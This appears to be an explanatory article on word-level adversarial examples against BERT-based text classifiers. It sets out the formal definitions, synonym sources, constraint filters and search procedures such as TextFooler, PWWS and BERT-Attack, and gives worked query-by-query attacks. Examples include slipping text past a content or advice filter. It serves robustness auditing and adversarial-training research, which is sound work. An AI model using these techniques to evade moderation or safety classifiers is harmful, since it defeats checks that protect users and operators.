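# Word-level adversarial examples for testing and retraining language models

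## Word-level adversarial examples and their two uses

A word-level adversarial example is a text with a few words replaced so that a trained model changes its answer but a reader would not. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for a sentiment classifier (a program that sorts texts into positive and negative) built on Google's language model BERT. The classifier labelled the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an automatic procedure replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled the review negative with 100% confidence.

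An altered text counts as an adversarial example only if the correct label stays the same and the model gets the original right but the altered text wrong. If the procedure had replaced "perfect" with "dreadful", a negative label would have been correct and would not have revealed a flaw in the model. Researchers call a procedure that looks for such changes an attack, even when the person running it owns the model and wants to improve it.

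### How a language model becomes a classifier

BERT has been a common target of these attacks since 2019. It is trained in two stages. For the first, called pre-training, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained a neural network on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with no human labels. They picked 15% of the word positions at random, replaced most of the words there with a blank, and adjusted the network's weights to predict the missing words from the context on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. The smaller of the two versions they released has 110 million weights.

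The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on texts that already carry labels, such as film reviews with a positive or negative rating. The developer adds one small layer on top of BERT, which computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top}).$$

Here $C$ is the vector (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) that the network outputs for a special marker at the start of every text, and $W$ is a table of new weights with one row per label. The product gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The 99% in the film review example is one such probability. Fine-tuning adjusts $W$ and all of BERT's own weights together to raise the probability of the correct label. Devlin and colleagues report that the fine-tuning needed to replicate any result in their paper takes at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors.

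The network works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for BERT has 30,000 entries. Common words are single tokens, and rare words are split into several. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learns during training. BERT adds a second vector for the token's position in the text and a third that marks which of two sentences it belongs to. Swapping "perfect" for "spotless" therefore changes the vectors the network receives. The model has no built-in dictionary of near-synonyms, so it treats the two words as similar only to the extent that it learned to in training, and that learning can be incomplete.

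### Why text is harder to alter than an image

Researchers first found adversarial examples in images, which are easier to attack than text. An attacker can change every pixel value by an amount too small to see, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how these changes add up. If a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can raise the sum by shifting every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with $n$ even though no single value moves by more than $\epsilon$. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score moves by 7. The paper's best-known demonstration, on a photograph, used this same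 $\epsilon$, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and their experiments supported this.

Little of this applies to text, because words are discrete. There is no word one thousandth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". An attacker can compute which direction to move a word's embedding to hurt the model's performance, but a small step in that direction produces a vector that matches no word. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) settled for the dictionary word closest to that direction. Their program changed a review beginning "I wouldn't rent this one" to begin "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". The classifier changed its label, but any reader would notice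 that something was wrong with the sentence.

Readers notice every change to a text, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. If nobody can see the difference between two pictures, nobody needs to check whether the second still shows a panda. A changed text does need checking, because one word can reverse its meaning. *HotFlip* (2017), an early paper on gradient-based attacks, warns about changing *good* to *bad*. Changing a name or number can alter the meaning just as much. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) compare a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 with one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. The two sentences share most of their words but report different events.

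Synonyms are safer, but *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that swapping them can still change what a sentence says, because a word has different meanings in different contexts. For example, "a cool film" and "a cold film" express different opinions. The paper also covers two ways a model can fail. It can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the meaning is the same, or not sensitive enough, keeping its answer when a new word should have changed it, and word-level adversarial examples expose only the first failure.

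### The formal definition

Let $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_L)$ be a text of $L$ words with correct label $y$, and let $f$ be a classifier that gets it right, so $f(x) = y$. For each position $i$ the tester draws up a list $S_i(x)$ of words that may stand there, always including the original word $x_i$. The allowed set contains every text that someone can build from these lists:

$$S(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S_i(x) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

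A word-level adversarial example is a member $\tilde{x}$ of $S(x)$ for which $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y$, in the notation of *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). Other researchers put a condition on the whole text. For example, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires a minimum similarity score between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$. Any such rule is a constraint, and adding one makes the allowed set smaller.

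Suppose the tester allows three choices each for "perfect", "performance" and "actor" and leaves "by" and "the" alone. The five-word review then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions, which a computer can try quickly. Longer texts have far more versions. With the word lists that Jia and colleagues used, the median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, had $10^{31}$ versions, and the largest count was $10^{271}$. Nobody can run a model on that many texts, so attacks have to search a tiny part of the set.

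Nor can a tester try each swap separately and add up the results. Chen, Ji and Evans, in *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, took a film review that a classifier rated positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "film" with "movies" left the positive score above 91%, and so did replacing "looking" with "researching" elsewhere in the review. Making both changes brought the score down to 27% and flipped the label. (The second swap produced "real lousy researching pair of gloves", which shows what a loose word list can let through.)

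The definition assumes that every text in $S(x)$ still deserves the label $y$, with no requirement that human readers agree. Where that assumption fails, a correct answer counts as an error. It therefore helps to have a separate term, valid example, for an altered text to which human readers still give the original label.

### Black-box and white-box access

How an attack searches depends on what the attacker can access. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits texts and receives the model's outputs, usually a label with its confidence score, but does not know the model's architecture, weights or training data. Each run of the model on one candidate text is a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it makes. Jin and colleagues' black-box attack, TextFooler, used an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT.

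A white-box attack also uses the model's weights. The attacker uses them to compute gradients, which estimate how much the model's output would change if the embedding at a given position changed. This makes it easy to find the influential words, whereas a black-box attacker has to delete or hide words one at a time and watch the score. HotFlip and the attack of Papernot and colleagues are white-box. A company can use white-box attacks to test its own classifier, but an outsider normally can't use them against an online service because they don't have access to the weights.

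Attacks that use a model's gradients and attacks that only query it can overlap. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) used gradients once, to list the words most likely to flip a classifier's prediction, and then attacked using only that list and ordinary queries. They imagine an insider leaking the list to outsiders. An attacker might also build examples on one model and try them on another. This often works with images, but the evidence from text is weaker. When Chen and colleagues transferred examples between BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network, only 5% to 10% of them still caused an error.

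### A short history

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06, tuned to a network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Researchers are still trying to explain the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

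Papernot and colleagues applied the idea to film reviews in 2016. They changed about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, and made a classifier mislabel every review in its own training set. They did not require the changes to preserve meaning, and left that problem to future work. In 2017, Jia and Liang avoided this problem by adding a sentence instead of replacing words. They attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph, adding a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph that did not contradict the correct answer. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers' scores fell by 3.4 points when the added sentence was a randomly chosen one of this kind.

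In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues returned to word replacement, requiring each new word to be a near-synonym that fit its context. Their black-box attack flipped an LSTM classifier's label on 97% of the film reviews it had originally labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. When twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

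Larger models pre-trained on billions of words can resist an attack better than an LSTM, but stronger attacks still fool them. In one of Chen and colleagues' two set-ups, the attack of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 93.5% of reviews against an LSTM and 45.5% against BERT. TextFooler, a stronger attack, cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) then used BERT's own word predictions to propose replacements, and cut another BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words.

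Findings still differ on how few words an attack needs to change. *HotFlip* reported that single-word flips were "not abundant" under its constraints. Xu and colleagues examined three later attacks on BERT and found that between 17% and 67% of the successes changed exactly one word. The models and the rules for a fair replacement both differed, and the rules probably explain a good part of the gap.

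### Auditing a model and supplying training data

In MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you*, Di Jin, who led the work on TextFooler, said word-level adversarial examples can be used to test how robust a model is and to make it more robust through further training.

The first use is to audit a model before release. Ordinary test accuracy is an average over naturally occurring texts, so a model can score well by relying on patterns that are usually right. An audit looks for cases where those patterns fail. The tester takes labelled texts that the model classifies correctly, runs an attack on each, and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of these texts for which the attack finds an error. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes a bank that wants a classifier to check its chatbot's replies for anything resembling financial advice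 before a customer reads them. The bank would want to know in advance whether swapping in one synonym could get such a reply past the check.

An audit also yields the failures themselves, which can be more useful than the failure rate. Xu and colleagues noticed that inserting the word "online" repeatedly made one classifier label business news as technology news. According to Chandler, about 30 words, or 0.1% of a 30,000-word vocabulary, accounted for almost half of all the flips in some applications, and a developer can act on a list that short.

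The second use is to add the examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues suggested this for images, and Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical. Training on adversarial digits cut their network's error on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In an early test on text, Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training set and trained a new model, which learned those reviews almost perfectly but was no harder to attack on new ones. Xu and colleagues got better results with single-word changes, reducing the success rate of their own attack by 30.4% on one classifier and 21.2% on another.

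Retraining requires better examples than auditing does. The developer copies each label from the original text instead of relabeling the altered one, and trusts that it still fits. If the alteration changed the text's meaning so that the label is now wrong, the model will look worse than it is in an audit and will learn from a false label in retraining.

A valid adversarial example shows that the model fails on that text. If an attack finds none, the model may still fail on a member of the allowed set that the search didn't reach. Only a proof that covers the whole set can rule this out.

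## Choosing which word changes to allow

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which word changes to allow. TextAttack, the toolkit that Morris and colleagues released in 2020, separates this decision from the search. Each attack has a goal (usually to get any wrong label from the model), a transformation that proposes replacement words, constraints that reject some of the results, and a search method that picks what to try next. The transformation and the constraints together determine which changes are allowed. Changing either one can change the success rate, even if the model and the search method stay the same.

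### Who will write the texts

The rules should depend on who will write the texts the model reads. A spammer trying to get past a filter will test many wordings and accept clumsy grammar, provided the recipient still understands the offer. Most writers aren't trying to fool a model, and for their texts the tester wants to know whether the model's answer stays the same under an ordinary change of wording. The rules should then allow only text that somebody might plausibly write. This applies to the bank that checks its own chatbot's replies for financial advice. A platform that moderates public comments gets both kinds of writer, so it will learn more by testing under each set of rules separately than under a compromise between them.

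*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible constraints into four kinds and illustrates each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
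| Overlap | Few characters differ | "a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Not every use needs all four. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper has to keep the grammar correct, while someone sharing a pirated document only has to keep the meaning, because readers know the text has been altered and don't mind. What looks suspicious also depends on the context, since a sentence that would pass in a kindergartner's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

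A word change that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give an example from entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid running in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. In topic classification, a change in meaning can leave the label the same. Replacing "Singapore" with "Malaysia" in a report about painkillers makes the report false but probably doesn't change its topic. A tester therefore needs to work out which words the label depends on and protect those in particular.

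### Where replacement words come from

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. The PWWS attack, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019), pools the WordNet synonyms from all of a word's senses without checking which sense the sentence uses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) illustrates the problem using the review "I highly recommend it". "Commend" is a synonym of "recommend" in the sense the reviewer intended, but "urge" is a synonym only in the sense of pushing for something, so "I highly urge it" changes the review's meaning.

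Chiang and Lee found that such mismatches were usual among 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news reports to fool a BERT topic classifier. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the report, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. In one report, the attack changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos", and replaced "blood" with "lineage" where a scientist was analysing a poisoned politician's blood. TextAttack's version of PWWS uses only two constraints, one that protects function words such as "the" and one against changing the same word twice, so no later step checks whether a replacement keeps the original meaning.

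WordNet also has gaps. For example, it lists no synonyms for "pie". *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses HowNet instead. HowNet labels each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words with sememes, which are basic units of meaning, from a set of about 2,000. The method allows one word to replace another if a sense of each has the same sememes. This gave 13.9 replacements per word on IMDB film reviews, compared with 3.6 from WordNet. The replacements for "pie" were cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, cake, pizza, chocolate and dozens more.

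Zang and colleagues count many of these substitutions as appropriate. They may be in a film review, where the sentiment hardly depends on what was in the dish, but a system that answers questions about the text should distinguish a pie from a ham. As with WordNet, the method can also match a sense of the word other than the one used in the sentence.

Word embeddings are a third source. A program can list the words whose vectors lie closest to the original's, but ordinary embeddings come from the company words keep, and opposites keep the same company. In a widely used set of embeddings called GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north" and "south", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adjust the vectors to fix this. With $d(u,w) = 1 - \cos(u,w)$ as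 the distance between the adjusted vectors of two words, and $d_0$ as the distance before adjustment, their procedure minimises

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d(u,w)) \;+ \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d(u,w) \;+ \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d(u,w) - d_0(u,w)).$$

The antonym term pushes antonyms apart until the cosine between their vectors is zero. The synonym term pulls synonyms together, and the last term keeps words that started close together from drifting apart. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and a run took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

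TextFooler and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues both use these counter-fitted vectors. Counter-fitting removes most antonyms from a word's neighbours, but each word still has one vector for all its senses, so its neighbours are the same in every sentence. For "pie", the method of Alzantot and colleagues offered "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker", presumably because "cobbler" can mean a dessert or a shoemaker. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" could be replaced with "broke".

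The BAE attack uses a masked language model to propose words that fit the sentence. It hides a word and takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers. These suit the grammar but need not mean the same as the hidden word. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", one likely filler is "bad". Li and colleagues leave the original word visible while BERT makes its predictions because, they note, if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. For sentiment tasks, they also use a dictionary to remove antonyms, but they concede that some antonyms and irrelevant words still get through.

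Chiang and Lee used WordNet to check lists of 30 candidate replacements from counter-fitted vectors and from BERT. The lists from counter-fitted vectors contained an average of 1.2 synonyms, including those for the wrong sense of the word. BERT's lists averaged 0.7 when the original word was visible and 0.4 when it was hidden. About 27 to 29 of the 30 candidates were neither synonyms nor antonyms nor other forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee treat nearly all of these as invalid, but they had no human readers check them, and WordNet can miss acceptable replacements. For example, one of BERT's candidates for "sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" was "announces", which most editors would accept. But the neighbours of "sets" in the counter-fitted vectors included "gambling" and "toys", so the filters have many unsuitable candidates to remove.

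### What each automatic filter catches

A **word-vector similarity** filter rejects a replacement if the cosine between its vector and the original word's falls below a threshold. Chiang and Lee tested how well the cosine separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of replacement, using a score on which 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 against antonyms, at least 0.90 against random words, and 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it was 0.43, which is worse than chance. Those forms tend to lie closer to the original than right-sense synonyms do, so raising the threshold removes the synonyms first.

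**Sentence-encoder similarity.** A sentence encoder turns a whole passage into one vector, and the filter compares the vectors from before and after the change. This catches some bad swaps. In a phrase about "expressive" faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and with "diction" when it was off. But changing a few words has little effect on the similarity score. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news reports and measured the cosine similarity with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, the one most attacks use. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and even random common words mostly kept the score above roughly 0.80. Attacks often set their minimum score at 0.85 or lower.

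Garg and Ramakrishnan's results show the same weakness. A version of BAE that both inserts and replaces words scored higher on sentence similarity than the version that only replaces them, yet human readers recovered the original label less often. This also weakens Li and colleagues' argument that longer candidate lists are acceptable because similarity scores fell by less than 2%.

Requiring each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word prevents some broken sentences. But part-of-speech taggers make mistakes, and many English words can be more than one part of speech. Jin and colleagues list "A man with headphones is motorcycle" among TextFooler's errors, where "motorcycle" replaced "biking".

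**Grammar checker.** LanguageTool, a free proofreading program, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples, so adding it to the rules removes many of them. But it misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news reports in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per report into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per report. For example, it accepted "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal" as a main clause.

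**Cap on words changed.** Limiting how many words can change keeps the text recognisable but does little to protect its meaning. Zang and colleagues discard any example with more than 25% of its words changed, which permits 53 changes in a 215-word review and two in an eight-word sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that attacks on one collection of short questions gained little until they could change more than 20% of the words, and that even 50% was only three or four words. A fixed number is easier to interpret. One rule set in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* allows at most two changed words, requires a word similarity of at least 0.8 and filters by part of speech.

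The thresholds reported in a paper can differ from those used to produce its results. Jin and colleagues' paper gives TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, but according to a comment in TextAttack's source code, the released program used a looser threshold of 0.5. According to the same comment, the sentence filter was meant to compute similarity as $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sentence vectors, but the program left out the division by $\pi$. With a threshold of 0.5, the correct formula would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees, which is almost no constraint. The mistaken formula was much stricter, allowing angles only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.878.

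### Thresholds set by human judgement

Morris and colleagues used human judgments to choose their thresholds. They showed crowd workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They then generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98 because the average rater agreed that texts generated at that threshold kept their meaning. This threshold is specific to their encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity. The same score from another encoder would mean a different degree of similarity.

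They then put both thresholds and LanguageTool into TextFooler, kept its search procedure, and called the result TFAdjusted. They ran both attacks on BERT classifiers for IMDB and Yelp reviews, one-sentence film reviews (MR), and two entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They also removed the new constraints one at a time to see which mattered most. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

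| Rules | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler's own | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| TFAdjusted without grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| TFAdjusted without sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| TFAdjusted without word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 |

On MNLI the success rate fell from 95.1% to under 15%. The models and the search stayed the same, so the whole drop comes from the change in rules.

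The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler had under its own rules, even with the sentence threshold at 0.98 and the grammar checker running. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that changing a few words barely affects a sentence encoder's output. The grammar checker changed the success rate by at most two points.

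Stricter rules did improve the texts. In a survey of readers, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from between 3.0 and 3.5 out of 5 to about 4. They also changed what kind of word got through. Chiang and Lee sorted the replacements in successful attacks on a BERT news classifier by type. (These figures, in percent, come from a count in their appendix. It has more categories than the one behind the 20.2% for PWWS, which is why that attack's share is lower here.)

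| Attack | Source of words | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of same word | Antonym | None of these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PWWS | WordNet | 16.2 | 73.2 | 3.9 | 0 | 6.7 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 90.9 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 89.4 |
| TFAdjusted | Counter-fitted vectors | 4.3 | 9.6 | 43.2 | 0 | 42.9 |

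Right-sense synonyms are rare in every row. TFAdjusted has more of them than TextFooler, but its most common replacement is another form of the same word. For example, TFAdjusted changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Such changes tend to pass all three of its main filters because the word vectors are close, the sentence vectors are even closer, and LanguageTool often misses the error. Chiang and Lee conclude that TFAdjusted exposes a weakness in LanguageTool as much as in the classifier.

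For some purposes, I'd count it as a real failure when a classifier mislabels a text because "voted" has replaced "vote". Readers can still easily understand the text, and people learning English make similar mistakes. Such examples are invalid for a tester who wants only fluent text.

### One sentence under loose and strict rules

Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen film reviews from MR with the results of both attacks. One praises a film for "a great hook, some clever bits" and its characters, then calls it "only partly satisfying". BERT correctly rated it negative, with 60.8% confidence.

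TextFooler's rules allowed "bits" to be replaced with "smithereens", which changed BERT's prediction to positive with 50.4% confidence. Both words are plural nouns, and "some clever smithereens" is grammatical. The swap changes only one word in 21, which would satisfy any reasonable cap. The two words also share a sense, as in "blown to bits", so their vectors are fairly close. To reject this swap, a filter would have to account for what "bits" means in this sentence.

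For this review, the strict rules gave a better example of the same weakness. Under them, the attack used "traits" instead, and BERT rated the review positive with 56.9% confidence. "Some clever traits" is a little odd, but it still describes the film's good points, and the review's final verdict is unchanged.

This was the only one of the ten reviews on which the strict attack succeeded. The loose attack succeeded on nine, several of them because it could use words that changed the review's meaning. In one, it changed a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling to a story "pompous enough" to do so. BERT changed its answer to negative, and many readers would also have judged the altered review negative.

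### What a success rate leaves out

Attack success rates can be compared only if the tests used the same source of replacements, thresholds, encoder and cap. If one company reports that an attack succeeds on 85% of its test reviews and another reports 14%, the second company's model may be more robust, or both may have tested the same model under different rules, as in the IMDB example above.

A higher success rate under looser rules may not mean that the attack found more real failures. Zang and colleagues relaxed the limits on Alzantot and colleagues' attack and ran it on a BERT classifier for short film reviews. Its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of its successes that human readers judged valid fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures shows that about 49% of reviews had a valid adversarial example before the change and 47% after. The human figures come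 from samples of 200, so that difference means little, but the 17 extra points of success seem to have come almost entirely from invalid examples.

Rules that are too strict can exclude good substitutions and make a model look more robust than it is. Morris and colleagues concluded from TFAdjusted's low success rates that models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when the changes must preserve meaning and grammar. This conclusion covers only the changes their rules allow, and a threshold of 0.9 excludes many good synonyms along with the bad ones. The crowd workers judged word pairs out of context, so a word that is a good replacement only in some contexts would tend to score badly. Morris and colleagues say that some settings may call for fewer or looser constraints.

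Another of the ten reviews shows how strict rules can miss a real failure. The reviewer warns off anyone who dislikes religious films, but says "this could be a passable date film". BERT rated the review negative with 99.1% confidence. TextFooler replaced "passable" with "presentable", and BERT rated it positive with 86.6% confidence. To my eye the new version is just as lukewarm as the old one, so this looks like a large, genuine failure. Under the strict rules the attack found nothing, so an audit would have recorded the review as safe. A tester who can pay people to read the results can use looser rules and remove the invalid examples afterwards.

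## Searching for a change that breaks the model

Once the tester has fixed the rules, a program has to find a permitted version of the text that the model gets wrong. If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ allowed replacements, every position has $M+1$ options, counting the original word, so the number of altered versions is

$$(M+1)^N - 1.$$

A twelve-word sentence with ten possible replacements for each word has about 3.1 trillion versions. Trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about a century, so attacks use the model's outputs to choose which few versions to try. Most attacks track the model's confidence in the correct label, written $p_y(x)$. A change that lowers this confidence is progress even if the predicted label stays the same.

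### TextFooler's greedy search

TextFooler begins by finding out which words the model relies on. It deletes each word in turn, runs the model on what is left, and records how far the confidence falls. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of that word is

$$I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

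Next, TextFooler works down the ranking. For each word, it collects up to 50 near neighbours, discards those that fail the filters, and queries the model on each version that remains. If any of these versions flips the label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original text and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most, or the original word if every replacement raises it, and moves on to the next word. The search is greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never revisits a word. The attack fails if TextFooler reaches the end of the list without flipping the label.

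Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "The soup was cold but the friendly waiter saved our evening" positive with 94% confidence.

| Step | Confidence in "positive" | Queries so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the original | 94% | 1 |
| Delete each of the 11 words | without "saved" 61%, "friendly" 72%, "but" 80%, any other word 90% or more | 12 |
| Replace "saved" | "rescued" 88%, "spared" 79%, "salvaged" 67% | 15 |
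| Replace "friendly", keeping "salvaged" | "welcoming" 70%, "cordial" 52%, "genial" 46%, "amicable" 41% | 19 |

"But" ranks third, but TextFooler skips it because it is a function word. Two of the last four versions flip the label, one with "amicable" and one with "genial". "Amicable" lowers the model's confidence more, but TextFooler returns the version with "genial" if it is more similar to the original. The result is "The soup was cold but the genial waiter salvaged our evening", which readers would still call positive. The attack took 19 queries. If "soup", "cold", "waiter" and "evening" had four replacements each, the review would have 12,499 altered versions.

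The ranking takes one query per word, and the second stage takes one per replacement tried, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the text's length. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries per text to attack BERT on film reviews of about 20 words, and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words.

### How much the ranking helps

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy on the MR film reviews was 68.3% after this attack, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking, so the ranking seems essential.

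Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, found a much smaller effect when they let a random-order attack continue through the whole text. They tested three sources of replacement words on MR. Random order did 4.8 points worse than deletion ranking with one source, 0.6 points worse with another and 0.6 points better with the third. It also used fewer queries because it skipped the deletions. Ranking seems mainly to let an attack succeed with fewer changes.

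The order in which words are replaced matters more when the rules limit how much the whole text may differ from the original. On the longer Yelp reviews, with replacement words from HowNet, random order succeeded on 72.3% of texts and deletion ranking on 91.9%. The random attack probably reached that limit before it replaced the words that mattered.

TextFooler ranks the words only once, on the original text. In the invented review, replacing "saved" might make the classifier rely more on "evening", but the order would stay the same. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, rerank the remaining words after every replacement. Their white-box attack takes the vector that the network computes for the whole text, finds the nearest point at which the label would change, and picks the synonym that moves the vector furthest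 in that direction. Replacing "tedious" with "wordy" in one film review cut the confidence in the correct label from 99.4% to 40.2%.

The attack with repeated ranking fooled a recurrent network on 99.1% of IMDB reviews, compared with 84.1% for PWWS, and replaced fewer words. With a convolutional network on news reports, the two attacks' success rates were within one percentage point of each other, and the attack with repeated ranking replaced more words. The two attacks also choose synonyms differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of repeating the ranking.

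Another option is to train a second network to pick the words. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, did this with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good outcomes. Their program earned a reward when the tested model's confidence fell and a penalty when the text became less fluent or less similar to the original. It succeeded on 85.6% of MR reviews against BERT, compared with 80.5% for TextFooler under the same constraints. Its running time on IMDB hardly rose with text length, because it doesn't have to query the tested model once per word to rank the words. However, the program must first be trained, and Fang and colleagues warn that this training can give unstable results.

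### PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE

PWWS also changes words in order of importance, but its ranking depends on the available replacements too. A word may strongly affect the model's prediction yet have no synonym that lowers the model's confidence. PWWS therefore scores each word by multiplying the fall in confidence when an unknown-word marker replaces it by the largest fall that any of its permitted replacements causes.

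Suppose the marker has the same effect as deletion in the restaurant review. "Saved" then scores 0.33 × 0.27 = 0.089, because replacing it with "salvaged" lowers the model's confidence from 94% to 67%. If replacing only "friendly" with "amicable" would lower it to 51%, "friendly" scores 0.22 × 0.43 = 0.095 and is replaced first. PWWS has to query the model with every replacement for every word before it changes anything, which takes 23 extra queries here.

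BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with BERT's blank marker instead of deleting it. It differs more in how it finds replacements. Li and colleagues run a masked language model once over the original text and take its most likely words at every position. This is quick, but the proposals for later words don't reflect replacements the attack has already made.

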